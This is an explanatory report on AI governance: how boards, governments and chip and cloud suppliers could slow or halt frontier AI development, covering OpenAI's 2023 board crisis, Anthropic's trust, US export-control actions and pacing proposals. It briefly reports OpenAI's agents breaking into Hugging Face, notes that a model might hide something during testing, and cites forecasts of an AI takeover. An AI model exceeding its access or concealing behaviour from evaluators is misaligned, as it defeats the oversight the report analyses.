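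On Friday 17 November, these four dismissed Altman on a video call. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. They made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

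On Saturday, investors pressed the board to bring Altman back. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff in a memo that the board had fired him over a breakdown in communication, not over malfeasance or the company's safety practices. Employees now had little reason to think the board was protecting anyone from danger.

On Sunday, Altman went to the office as a visitor to negotiate his return. The talks failed, and that night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Around midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

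On Monday, most of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman unless the directors resigned, and more kept signing. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The new board would consist of former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat.

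OpenAI's directors had clear authority to remove Altman. A law firm that reviewed the episode for the company concluded that they had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They were also willing to use that authority. Toner reportedly told executives that even the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission. But the directors had no practical way to sustain the decision, because they couldn't make hundreds of employees work for a replacement.

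The employees' threat to leave was believable because Microsoft had offered them jobs and had the computers they would need. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal in doubt. The board had done little to prepare for this. If it had shown staff its evidence and talked to Microsoft first, it might have done better, though it's hard to know. Staff would also have had much less to accept if the board had made a less drastic decision, such as delaying one model by a month.

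Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, describes a paper in which Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter compare OpenAI's directors with those of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it let independent directors overrule the parent company to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions in market value, overruled the directors, and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, so the directors brought about what they had wanted to prevent. Fried thinks the same happened at OpenAI, where Altman stayed and the board members most concerned about safety left.

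Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians of this kind: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. These cases show how much a board depends on people it can't command, though three are too few to show that such boards always fail. Automation would make a walkout less of a threat to the board, but it would also reduce the number of people a chief executive needs to defy the board.

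### OpenAI's present board

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became a public benefit corporation in which investors hold ordinary shares. The Foundation appoints every director of the business and can remove them.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged this plan. They let it go ahead after OpenAI had made several commitments:

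- On questions of safety and security, directors of the business must consider only the mission and leave shareholders' financial interests aside.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the board of the business. The chair may attend the latter's meetings and receive its information on safety.
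- Within a year, the Foundation had to have at least two directors, including the chair, who didn't also sit on the board of the business.
- The company must give notice of significant changes to its governance.

The first commitment is stronger than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation because it excludes profit from consideration entirely. The second gives a small group of directors the power to hold back a model without dismissing anyone. If that group had existed in 2023, it could have used this power and left Altman in his job.

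The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, the Foundation and the business share most of their directors, who are unlikely to overrule in one role what they approved in the other. Fried told Gioino in June 2026 that Altman had selected the current board himself, and that nearly every Foundation director also served on the board of the business. Second, the committee's clearest power is over releases. It also oversees safety practices in general, which may let it demand safeguards for a model in internal use, but the commitments don't require its approval before a training run starts or staff begin using a model.

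The commitments may not be permanent either. Fried wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify them if they got in the way of selling shares to the public.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's arrangement is more complicated, and for years outsiders could see only part of it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the trust agreement could easily leave the trust without practical power, even if nobody intended this. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust's terms were still undisclosed as of 22 October 2026. Four days later Anthropic filed to go public. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement and the founders' agreement among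 the documents Anthropic published.

The trust holds a single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that shareholders elect the other three in a general vote. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of that vote, so the founders decide who gets those three seats. The public's shares carry the remaining 49.9 per cent. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but their shares have no vote on general matters.

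Founder control of Anthropic ends after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven co-founders still at the company, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Until then, the founders can give away nearly all of their other shares without losing their voting majority. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, their votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. When founder control ends, directors will start serving staggered three-year terms, which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes as a traditional defence against hostile takeovers.

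The trust's share has no expiry date, but its powers can change. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes three ways to change them. The trustees and shareholders could agree on an amendment. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained a board majority. A large enough majority of shareholders could amend the terms without the trustees' consent, and the majority required would grow over time.

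Fried considers this last route, which he calls a kill switch, the best feature of the design. He expects that trustees won't go too far if they know investors can remove them. But trustees who back down whenever investors strongly object would be little help in a costly pause.

The flotation seems to have changed who has final control over Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees receive a special class of share for voting on certain limited matters, and they lose it if they join a competitor. If this reading is right, public investors can't remove the trust by themselves, which protects it from pressure for quick profits, but the people who can remove it include the executives it is supposed to check. An alliance of founders and staff like the one that backed Altman at OpenAI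 could overrule the trust by voting, without having to threaten to leave as his supporters did.

The trust hasn't always kept the board majority it is entitled to. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that one of the four board seats the trust fills was vacant in early October, after a director had resigned in May, so the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He almost certainly couldn't have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but he could have broken one over a model's release. The trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the vacant seat.

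The trustees also have little direct say over AI development. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that, according to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. If the trustees objected to a training run, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them and wait for the new directors to vote. By contrast, OpenAI's committee can halt a release itself.

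The trust's membership makes such a confrontation seem even less likely. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation, and the other members are Bernanke, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October. None of the four is mainly known for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

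### Companies that founders control outright

Other frontier developers don't have a comparable body. Mark Zuckerberg has roughly 60 per cent of the votes at Meta because his shares carry ten votes each, although he owns a much smaller part of the company. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have a little over half the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for more legal independence, but the talks failed in 2021. Elon Musk has a large majority of the votes at SpaceX, which owns xAI. xAI was a public benefit corporation too, but it gave up that status in 2024.

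| Company | Who chooses most directors | If the board and the chief executive disagree |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The board can dismiss Altman, but in 2023 staff and investors forced it to back down |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board can dismiss Amodei, but founders and employees may be able to overrule the trust |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin | The outcome depends on whether the two founders support Sundar Pichai |
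| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg can replace the directors |
| SpaceX | Musk | Musk can replace the directors |

Founder control has one advantage for pacing, which is that Zuckerberg or Musk could stop a training run without worrying that shareholders would vote them out. But if either refused to stop, the board couldn't resist him for long. The case for boards therefore applies to two of these five companies, and at both it depends on what the directors know.

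### What directors learn, and when

Toner later said that OpenAI's board learned from Twitter that the company had launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It was OpenAI's most important release up to then, and the directors were legally in charge of the company. Executives must now brief the Safety and Security Committee on the safety tests for major models.

At Anthropic, the board hears about risk decisions from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the two people whose decisions it might need to reverse. Its regular updates come months apart. According to KSL, the members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who also runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both have experience running large organisations, but they would need a lot of help to judge whether a model had hidden something during testing.

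The trustees may ask Anthropic for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, but they have to know what to ask for. Morley and colleagues also note that the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information. Anthropic must warn the trust before taking certain actions. As examples, loops gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of most of the company's shares. Neither would cover an ordinary training run or the first internal use of a new model. The trustees comment publicly on the company's progress in Anthropic's annual public benefit report (*2026 Public Benefit Report*, 2026).

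Boards can act quickly, as OpenAI's directors did when they dismissed Altman on less than a day's notice. The harder problem for boards is knowing when they need to meet. A board that meets quarterly can consider every generation of models if each takes three months, but if automated research cuts that to two weeks, about six generations will pass between meetings unless someone inside the company alerts the board.

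There is no public record of any board stopping a training run or an internal deployment. The dismissal of Altman didn't halt a particular model either. Executives announced OpenAI's pauses in 2026 and Anthropic's training delay, and neither company attributed them to its directors. The directors may have pressed for them in private, since an executive who expects a refusal will often change the plan before the board votes. In 2025 Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, said the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had added safeguards. He declined to say whether the committee had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential.

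## The case that governments can step in

A government can give the same order to every frontier company in its territory on the same day, while a board can give orders to only one company. This would answer executives' most common objection to slowing down, which is that a rival would carry on without them. A government also does not need a company's consent, because it can fine those that disobey and, if that fails, send in the police.

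The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who model AI takeoffs, makes the boldest version of this case. In August 2026, soon after employees of frontier companies had asked the US government for help with pacing, the group argued that Washington could already require pacing "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time", although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective. If this is right, the US government already has the authority and the means to act at several decision points, and mainly lacks the willingness.

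### Four ways to pace

The group proposes four measures, starting with the easiest to carry out. It would use a pause as a stopgap until auditors were ready. It advises using either minimum shares of compute or an age limit on research models, but not both.

1. A temporary pause. The government orders companies to stop improving their most capable models, including those they use only internally. A simple way to enforce this is to make companies spend all their compute on running existing models for outside customers and leave any spare chips idle. Engineers could still find cheaper ways to run those models, and a company that saw the order coming could stockpile training data. But nobody could train a new frontier model.

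2. Minimum shares of compute, such as 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. A company might cheat by getting a customer to generate training data and send it back, so it must also agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Embedded evaluators check how it uses its machines. They don't have to judge whether an experiment is really about safety, which is very hard for an outsider. Instead they check that the company has published the results and nearly all the code. If a company did capabilities research with this compute, it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors. The safety share would start at around 5 per cent and rise once the rules worked.

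3. An age limit on models that do AI research, such as nine months from the end of training. Customers would then probably get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it to build the next one, which reverses the usual order. The rule costs little if AI progresses slowly and a great deal if it progresses fast, so people who doubt that a rapid takeoff is possible have less reason to oppose it. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that it would be hard to define when training ends, since companies can keep adjusting a model long after its main training run.

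4. A cap on risk. Several outside assessors estimate how likely a company's work is to cause an irreversible catastrophe over a set period, and the company must keep the average of their estimates below a limit, such as 1 per cent a month. It can do this by slowing down, or by choosing a safer design or watching its models more closely. The AI Futures Project considers this the best of the four if competent people run it. But the estimates are matters of judgement. Companies would press assessors to lower them, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

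### What the measures would achieve

Suppose a company has a million chips and plans to use 300,000 of them for three months to train its next model. Under the 70 and 25 per cent minimums, 700,000 chips serve customers and 250,000 do published safety research, which leaves 50,000. The same training run would take 18 months, even if the company gave up all its other experiments. The delay would be somewhat shorter in practice, because safety research also produces ideas that make models more capable. The AI Futures Project treats this benefit as equivalent to another 5 per cent of the company's compute.

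A fixed percentage also becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. If this company tripled its fleet every year, 5 per cent of its fleet in two years would equal 45 per cent of today's fleet. A regulator would therefore have to keep adjusting the minimums, and to do that it would need reliable measurements of the models inside each company.

The AI Futures Project ran both the compute minimums and the age limit through its model of AI progress, assuming that the compute minimums would begin when AI could fully automate software engineering. In the model, the minimums add most of their extra time early, while AI is still relatively weak, whereas the age limit allows faster progress at first and slows it more later. The group values extra time more when it comes late in the takeoff, because going too fast is more dangerous then and better AI systems are available to help with safety.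 The age limit therefore looks preferable, though the group expects a well-run risk cap to do better than either.

The group also illustrates the risk cap with figures. At full speed, going from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything might take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The cap might reduce that chance to 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, this allows each one a risk of roughly 1 per cent per month, because their combined risk would then reach 40 per cent after about 17 months. By comparison, the US aviation regulator accepts no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The group acknowledges that its limit is enormously high, and a government that adopted it would have to defend it in public.

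China limits how long the United States could slow down alone. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. Slowing down alone could therefore gain about a year at most, while an international agreement might gain years or even decades.

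### Whether US law allows it

Another reader replied to the proposal that "there is no law that lets anyone do this." They pointed out that no federal statute mentions training runs or shares of compute, and argued that the president's emergency powers and the laws on defence production are a poor fit. A new regulation takes one to two years to write, and companies can then challenge it in court. Passing a new statute first would bring the total to four to six years. The AI Futures Project concedes that some of its measures may need an act of Congress, for example to create an agency that could force companies to accept audits.

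The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows a president who has declared an emergency to block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the act does not authorise tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress for executive actions of great economic and political significance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough, so the ruling doesn't establish that judges would use the doctrine to reject other new uses of the act. The case was also about a power to tax, which the act never mentions, whereas it does mention a power to prohibit. A bigger obstacle to using the act to pace AI development is its requirement of a foreign interest, which is hard to find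 when an American company trains a model on its own machines in Texas.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 fits better than the reader suggested. It allows the president to allocate materials, services and facilities to promote national defence. Regulations under the act allow orders to stop or reduce production of an item, or to divert facilities to another purpose, and minimum shares of compute would do something similar. In 1942 the government used older wartime laws to close gold mines it considered inessential so that the miners could do more useful work, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that it owed the owners no compensation. But that precedent comes from a declared war. In 2023 President Biden used the 1950 act only to make companies report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A court might well doubt that holding back American AI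 promotes national defence.

The U.S. government may be able to step in fairly quickly. Rules under the Defense Production Act need only 30 days of public comment, and the government can skip this step in urgent cases. Courts can also rule quickly, though not always in the government's favor. The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman less than two months after he seized the country's steel mills in 1952.

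Congress can move fast too, but usually after a disaster. It passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate accounting about eight months after Enron went bankrupt. President Bush signed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and three days after its introduction. Pacing is meant to prevent a disaster, so its supporters can't count on that urgency unless a smaller incident creates it.

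A president could probably order a pause within days and keep it in force for at least a few weeks while the courts considered it. That might be enough to delay one training run or keep a dangerous model out of use. A system of auditors and compute shares that lasted through an entire takeoff would almost certainly need a new law.

### What Washington did in June 2026

Governments can also get their way without clear legal authority. The US government did so twice in one month, just after promising a milder approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order, which Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a voluntary review of new models. Officials design a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".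 Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

The same part of the order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. According to The Next Web, an earlier draft would have required a 90-day review, but Trump refused to sign it in May because he worried it could weaken America's lead.

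Ten days after the order, at 5.21 pm on a Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals from using the company's two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic would have to apply for licences and would face penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic couldn't reliably identify foreign users, so it switched both models off for all customers that night. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, but it considered the method minor and said other companies' models could do the same things.

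The government hadn't published the letter or named its legal basis. Just Security thought the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The act also exempts Commerce from the usual rulemaking procedure and most court review, so the reader's figure of one to two years didn't apply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that the executive order's promise not to require licences didn't cover export controls.

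Lawyers disagreed about whether the letter was lawful. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review was more sceptical and questioned whether giving someone access to a model counts as an "export" or a "release" under Commerce's own rules. No court settled the question, because Anthropic obeyed and negotiated. MeriTalk reported that Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against hacking and to cooperate more with the government. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and customers began to regain access the next day. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and didn't need to (S&P Global, 2026).

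The government didn't need a legal order to get OpenAI to restrict a model. In late June the White House asked the company to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, quoted Sam Altman telling staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI complied but said that such vetting shouldn't become the norm (NBC Palm Springs, *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model*, 2026). Officials regarded the model as about as capable as the two that Anthropic had just had to withdraw, so OpenAI's executives knew that they might have to withdraw theirs if they refused.

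These cases are good evidence against the claim that government is always too slow. One letter took two models offline within hours, and a request was enough to delay a third. The cases are weaker evidence that the government could control the pace of a takeoff. Both times, it was worried about hacking by users and acted on the release of models that the companies had already built. The letter to Anthropic also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, which shows that export rules can affect internal deployment. But by Anthropic's account, American staff could still use the models for research. An export rule would do little to stop American employees from training a model in an American data centre.

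Informal pressure also depends on what officials know and care about. Companies that can't see the rules may struggle to plan for or challenge them. Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House would show its framework for reviewing models only to selected companies. Fortune (2026) added that neither the public nor much of the industry would learn which models it covered. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), asked whether the voluntary reviews might become a way to extract concessions from developers. Such leverage could make the government more powerful than the order suggests, but nobody outside could tell whether it used that power to reduce risk.

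### Bills and a task force

A statute could give the government a clearer right to act, and the AI Kill Switch Act is the most direct attempt at one. A Democrat and a Republican sponsor the bill, which Congressman Ted Lieu announced on 23 July in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario". Rozen (2026) explained in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* that this means a model taking a risky action its developer didn't intend.

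The bill addresses incidents like OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which the company had disclosed days earlier. It would probably give the government more authority and means to act at that decision point, since a developer would have to build the shutdown switch beforehand. But the department would still have to find out about an incident in time, and internal agents can do a lot of damage before anyone alerts the government. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objected that lawmakers had not made clear who would use such a switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. These details matter because shutting down one group of agents causes little disruption, but shutting down a model that hospitals and banks depend on could itself cause harm.

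The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing an advanced AI system unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

Anthropic has drafted its own bill. Politico published the confidential draft in October 2026, and The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main frontier AI bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. Six weeks later, Amodei asked for a blocking power that sounds broader, because safeguards can be inadequate long before anyone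 can prove that a catastrophe is imminent.

Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal AI policy. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would help to lead it. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) added that it would consult groups including AI companies, religious organisations and consumers. But Trump didn't explain what it could make a company do, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026). Its leaders may be able to gather information easily, since Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies. Trump said its purpose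 was to keep the United States ahead in AI, so it is unlikely to order a slowdown.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government's hardest fight with a frontier company was over how the military could use AI. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for autonomous lethal warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to require that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term. Press reports at the time said he also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude on his terms.

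Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 3 March Hegseth declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk, and that three days later an official ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Such a label can also hurt a company's other business, because it affects contractors who work on those systems.

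Two courts then ruled differently on two versions of the label, each based on a different law. In August a federal court in California found that one version was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continued use of Claude was a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. It accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of the risk.

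On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has overturned rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

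The dispute is mixed evidence of government leverage. The government could seriously harm a company within days and defend at least part of its action in court months later, but it didn't get the contract terms it wanted. Anthropic gave up the business instead, which it could do because the Pentagon was only one customer. Anthropic didn't have that option in June, when the Commerce Department's letter made it unlawful to keep serving foreign users and the company had to comply or risk penalties. A legal prohibition is therefore likely to work much better than the threat of a lost contract for controlling the pace of AI development.

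The dispute also shows that governments don't always use their power to promote caution. Hegseth used it to remove restrictions that a company had placed on its own technology. The government argued that a developer's continuing influence over its model was a danger, but the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep enough influence to shut their models down. A company could reasonably worry that complying with one part of the government would lead another to punish it.

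### Pacing only beyond a threshold

A more cautious proposal is meant to make intervention acceptable to people who don't want to slow AI down now. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that generally favours faster innovation, proposes an "if-then" version of pacing. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute from that research to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, or making models safer and society more resilient.

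IFP points out that under such a rule, AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The rule is meant to prevent sudden jumps in capability from arriving every week or every day. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, wants aggressive pacing to begin around the time AI can fully automate coding, and some of its members think it would be good to start immediately.

The two groups disagree partly because the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's tests suggest that its recent Mythos models put AI on a faster trend, but as of August 2026 Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration. A government that had tied its threshold to the speed of progress would have to decide whose measurements to believe. METR projects that AI will be doing more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032, though IFP notes that even full automation might only keep progress on its present trend.

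Most of IFP's 23 recommendations are therefore about preparing to act. Congress would give CAISI, the government's model-testing body, at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly. CAISI and the industry would develop ways to verify how companies and countries use their chips, including a data centre where outsiders could check every workload. Intelligence agencies would learn to monitor large computing projects abroad. The US would work with China on joint guidelines for handling rapid gains in AI capability.

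IFP chose measures that would be useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless, and that wouldn't put careful companies at a disadvantage. This makes them easier to pass than a pause. They would mainly give the government information and the means to act, and each of the AI Futures Project's measures would work better with both. But an if-then rule works only if officials act when its condition is met, and IFP leaves open how long they would have to decide if progress became exponential. If the threshold is close to the point where AI can improve itself within weeks, AI may have passed both by the time a government gets confirmation. It would be safer to set the threshold lower and accept some false alarms.

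### Brussels and Beijing

Unlike US agencies, the European Commission already has a clear statutory right to act against a dangerous model. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and require the company to reduce a serious risk. Where necessary, it can order the company to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

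This gives the Commission strong leverage over releases, because few companies want to lose European customers. But a company can choose to withhold a model from the European Union, as Meta did in 2024 with a new version of Llama because of uncertainty about regulation. Even after a recall, the weights would remain on American servers and the company could keep using the model internally. Although the Commission can penalize a company for ignoring European rules, it therefore has no practical way to stop a training run in Texas.

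The Chinese state has much more control over companies in its territory. Under rules in force since 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. Like most Western rules, these don't apply to AI that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public. But the government has never relied on written rules alone, and it has acted against companies that could not expect a court to protect them. In November 2020 it halted the payments company Ant Group's stock market listing two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, regulators ordered app stores to remove its app, and a year later they fined it more than $1 billion.

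If China's leaders wanted to stop a training run at DeepSeek or Alibaba, they could probably do it within days. Communist Party committees inside large companies, and the state's small but influential stakes in some of them, would help officials find out what the companies were doing. So far the government has mostly pushed its companies to catch up with American ones, and it has little reason to hold them back while they are behind. Its power matters more for an agreement with the United States, since Beijing could make Chinese companies keep to a limit. American negotiators would need a way to check that it had done so. In return, they would have to promise to restrain American companies, which could challenge the restrictions in court.

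## The case that cloud and chip suppliers can say no

Every frontier company depends on hardware that other companies make, and most rent at least some of it. If the suppliers refused to provide hardware, a chief executive determined to train a new model would have nothing to train it on. On this view, suppliers could stop a dangerous project even if the company's board didn't know about it and no law prohibited it.

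*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) sets out the standard version of this argument. AI needs data, algorithms and compute, and compute is the easiest of these to govern. Anyone can copy an algorithm for free, but chips are physical objects that people can count and withhold. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power, and very few companies can make the best chips.

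*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to companies that rent out computing power. It compares them to banks, which must check customers' identities and act against money laundering, and to airlines, which must sometimes refuse to board a passenger. A cloud company could similarly protect a customer's model from thieves, record how much compute each customer uses, check what customers say about their work, and cut off those that break the rules.

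*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and that the largest machines contained more than 100,000 AI chips. It puts the United States' share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about three quarters and China's at 15 per cent. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Few companies can afford to build at this scale, so a frontier company that lost a supplier would have few alternatives.

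### From chip-making machines to data centres

Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the smallest features on advanced chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype but hadn't yet made working chips with it. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses ASML's machines to manufacture most of the world's advanced AI chips. These chips also need high-bandwidth memory, fast memory that sits next to the processor, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

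Nvidia designs most AI chips. AMD competes with it but sells fewer, and Google and Amazon design their own, called TPUs and Trainium. The companies at the end of the chain install the chips in data centres and rent them out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have the largest cloud businesses, but Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX also rent large clusters to AI companies.

The companies near the start of the supply chain have the fewest competitors, but their refusals take the longest to have an effect. If ASML stopped shipping machines tomorrow, TSMC would keep making chips with the ones it has. Chips take months to make and test, and then somebody has to install them, so even a refusal by TSMC would mainly affect training runs well into the future. A cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, but the customer may already rent from other cloud companies.

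### What suppliers could do

| Lever | Where it could make a difference | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell chips or equipment | Training runs many months away | In use, mostly because of export controls |
| Suspending or ending a cloud contract | A training run, a release or an incident | Possible under some contracts, but without a well-known case against a frontier company |
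| Checking customers' identity | The start of a training run | Necessary in practice for customers with links to China |
| Reporting large training runs | The start of a training run | Feasible, but the US order behind it is gone |
| Verifying where chips are | The start of a training run abroad | Feasible, according to Nvidia in private; a bill is before Congress |
| Verifying what a data centre is computing | A pause or a capability threshold | Rough measurements exist, but the more reliable methods are still research |

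A cloud company could detect a large training run from little more than its billing records. A customer that keeps 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for 90 days uses 216 million chip-hours. At a typical 40 per cent of its top speed, each chip performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run takes about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ in President Biden's 2023 order. The order would also have made cloud companies report when foreign customers trained highly capable models, and Heim and colleagues wanted to extend such checks to American customers. President Trump revoked the order, which left the plan without a legal basis.

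Heim and colleagues think cloud companies can probably also distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model. But the companies can't tell what data a customer is training on, or whether it has carried out a particular safety test, unless they see its code and data. This is a serious limitation during a gradual takeoff. Thousands of copies of a model are running inference whether they are answering customers' questions or doing AI research, so a cloud company could easily mistake automated research for ordinary business.

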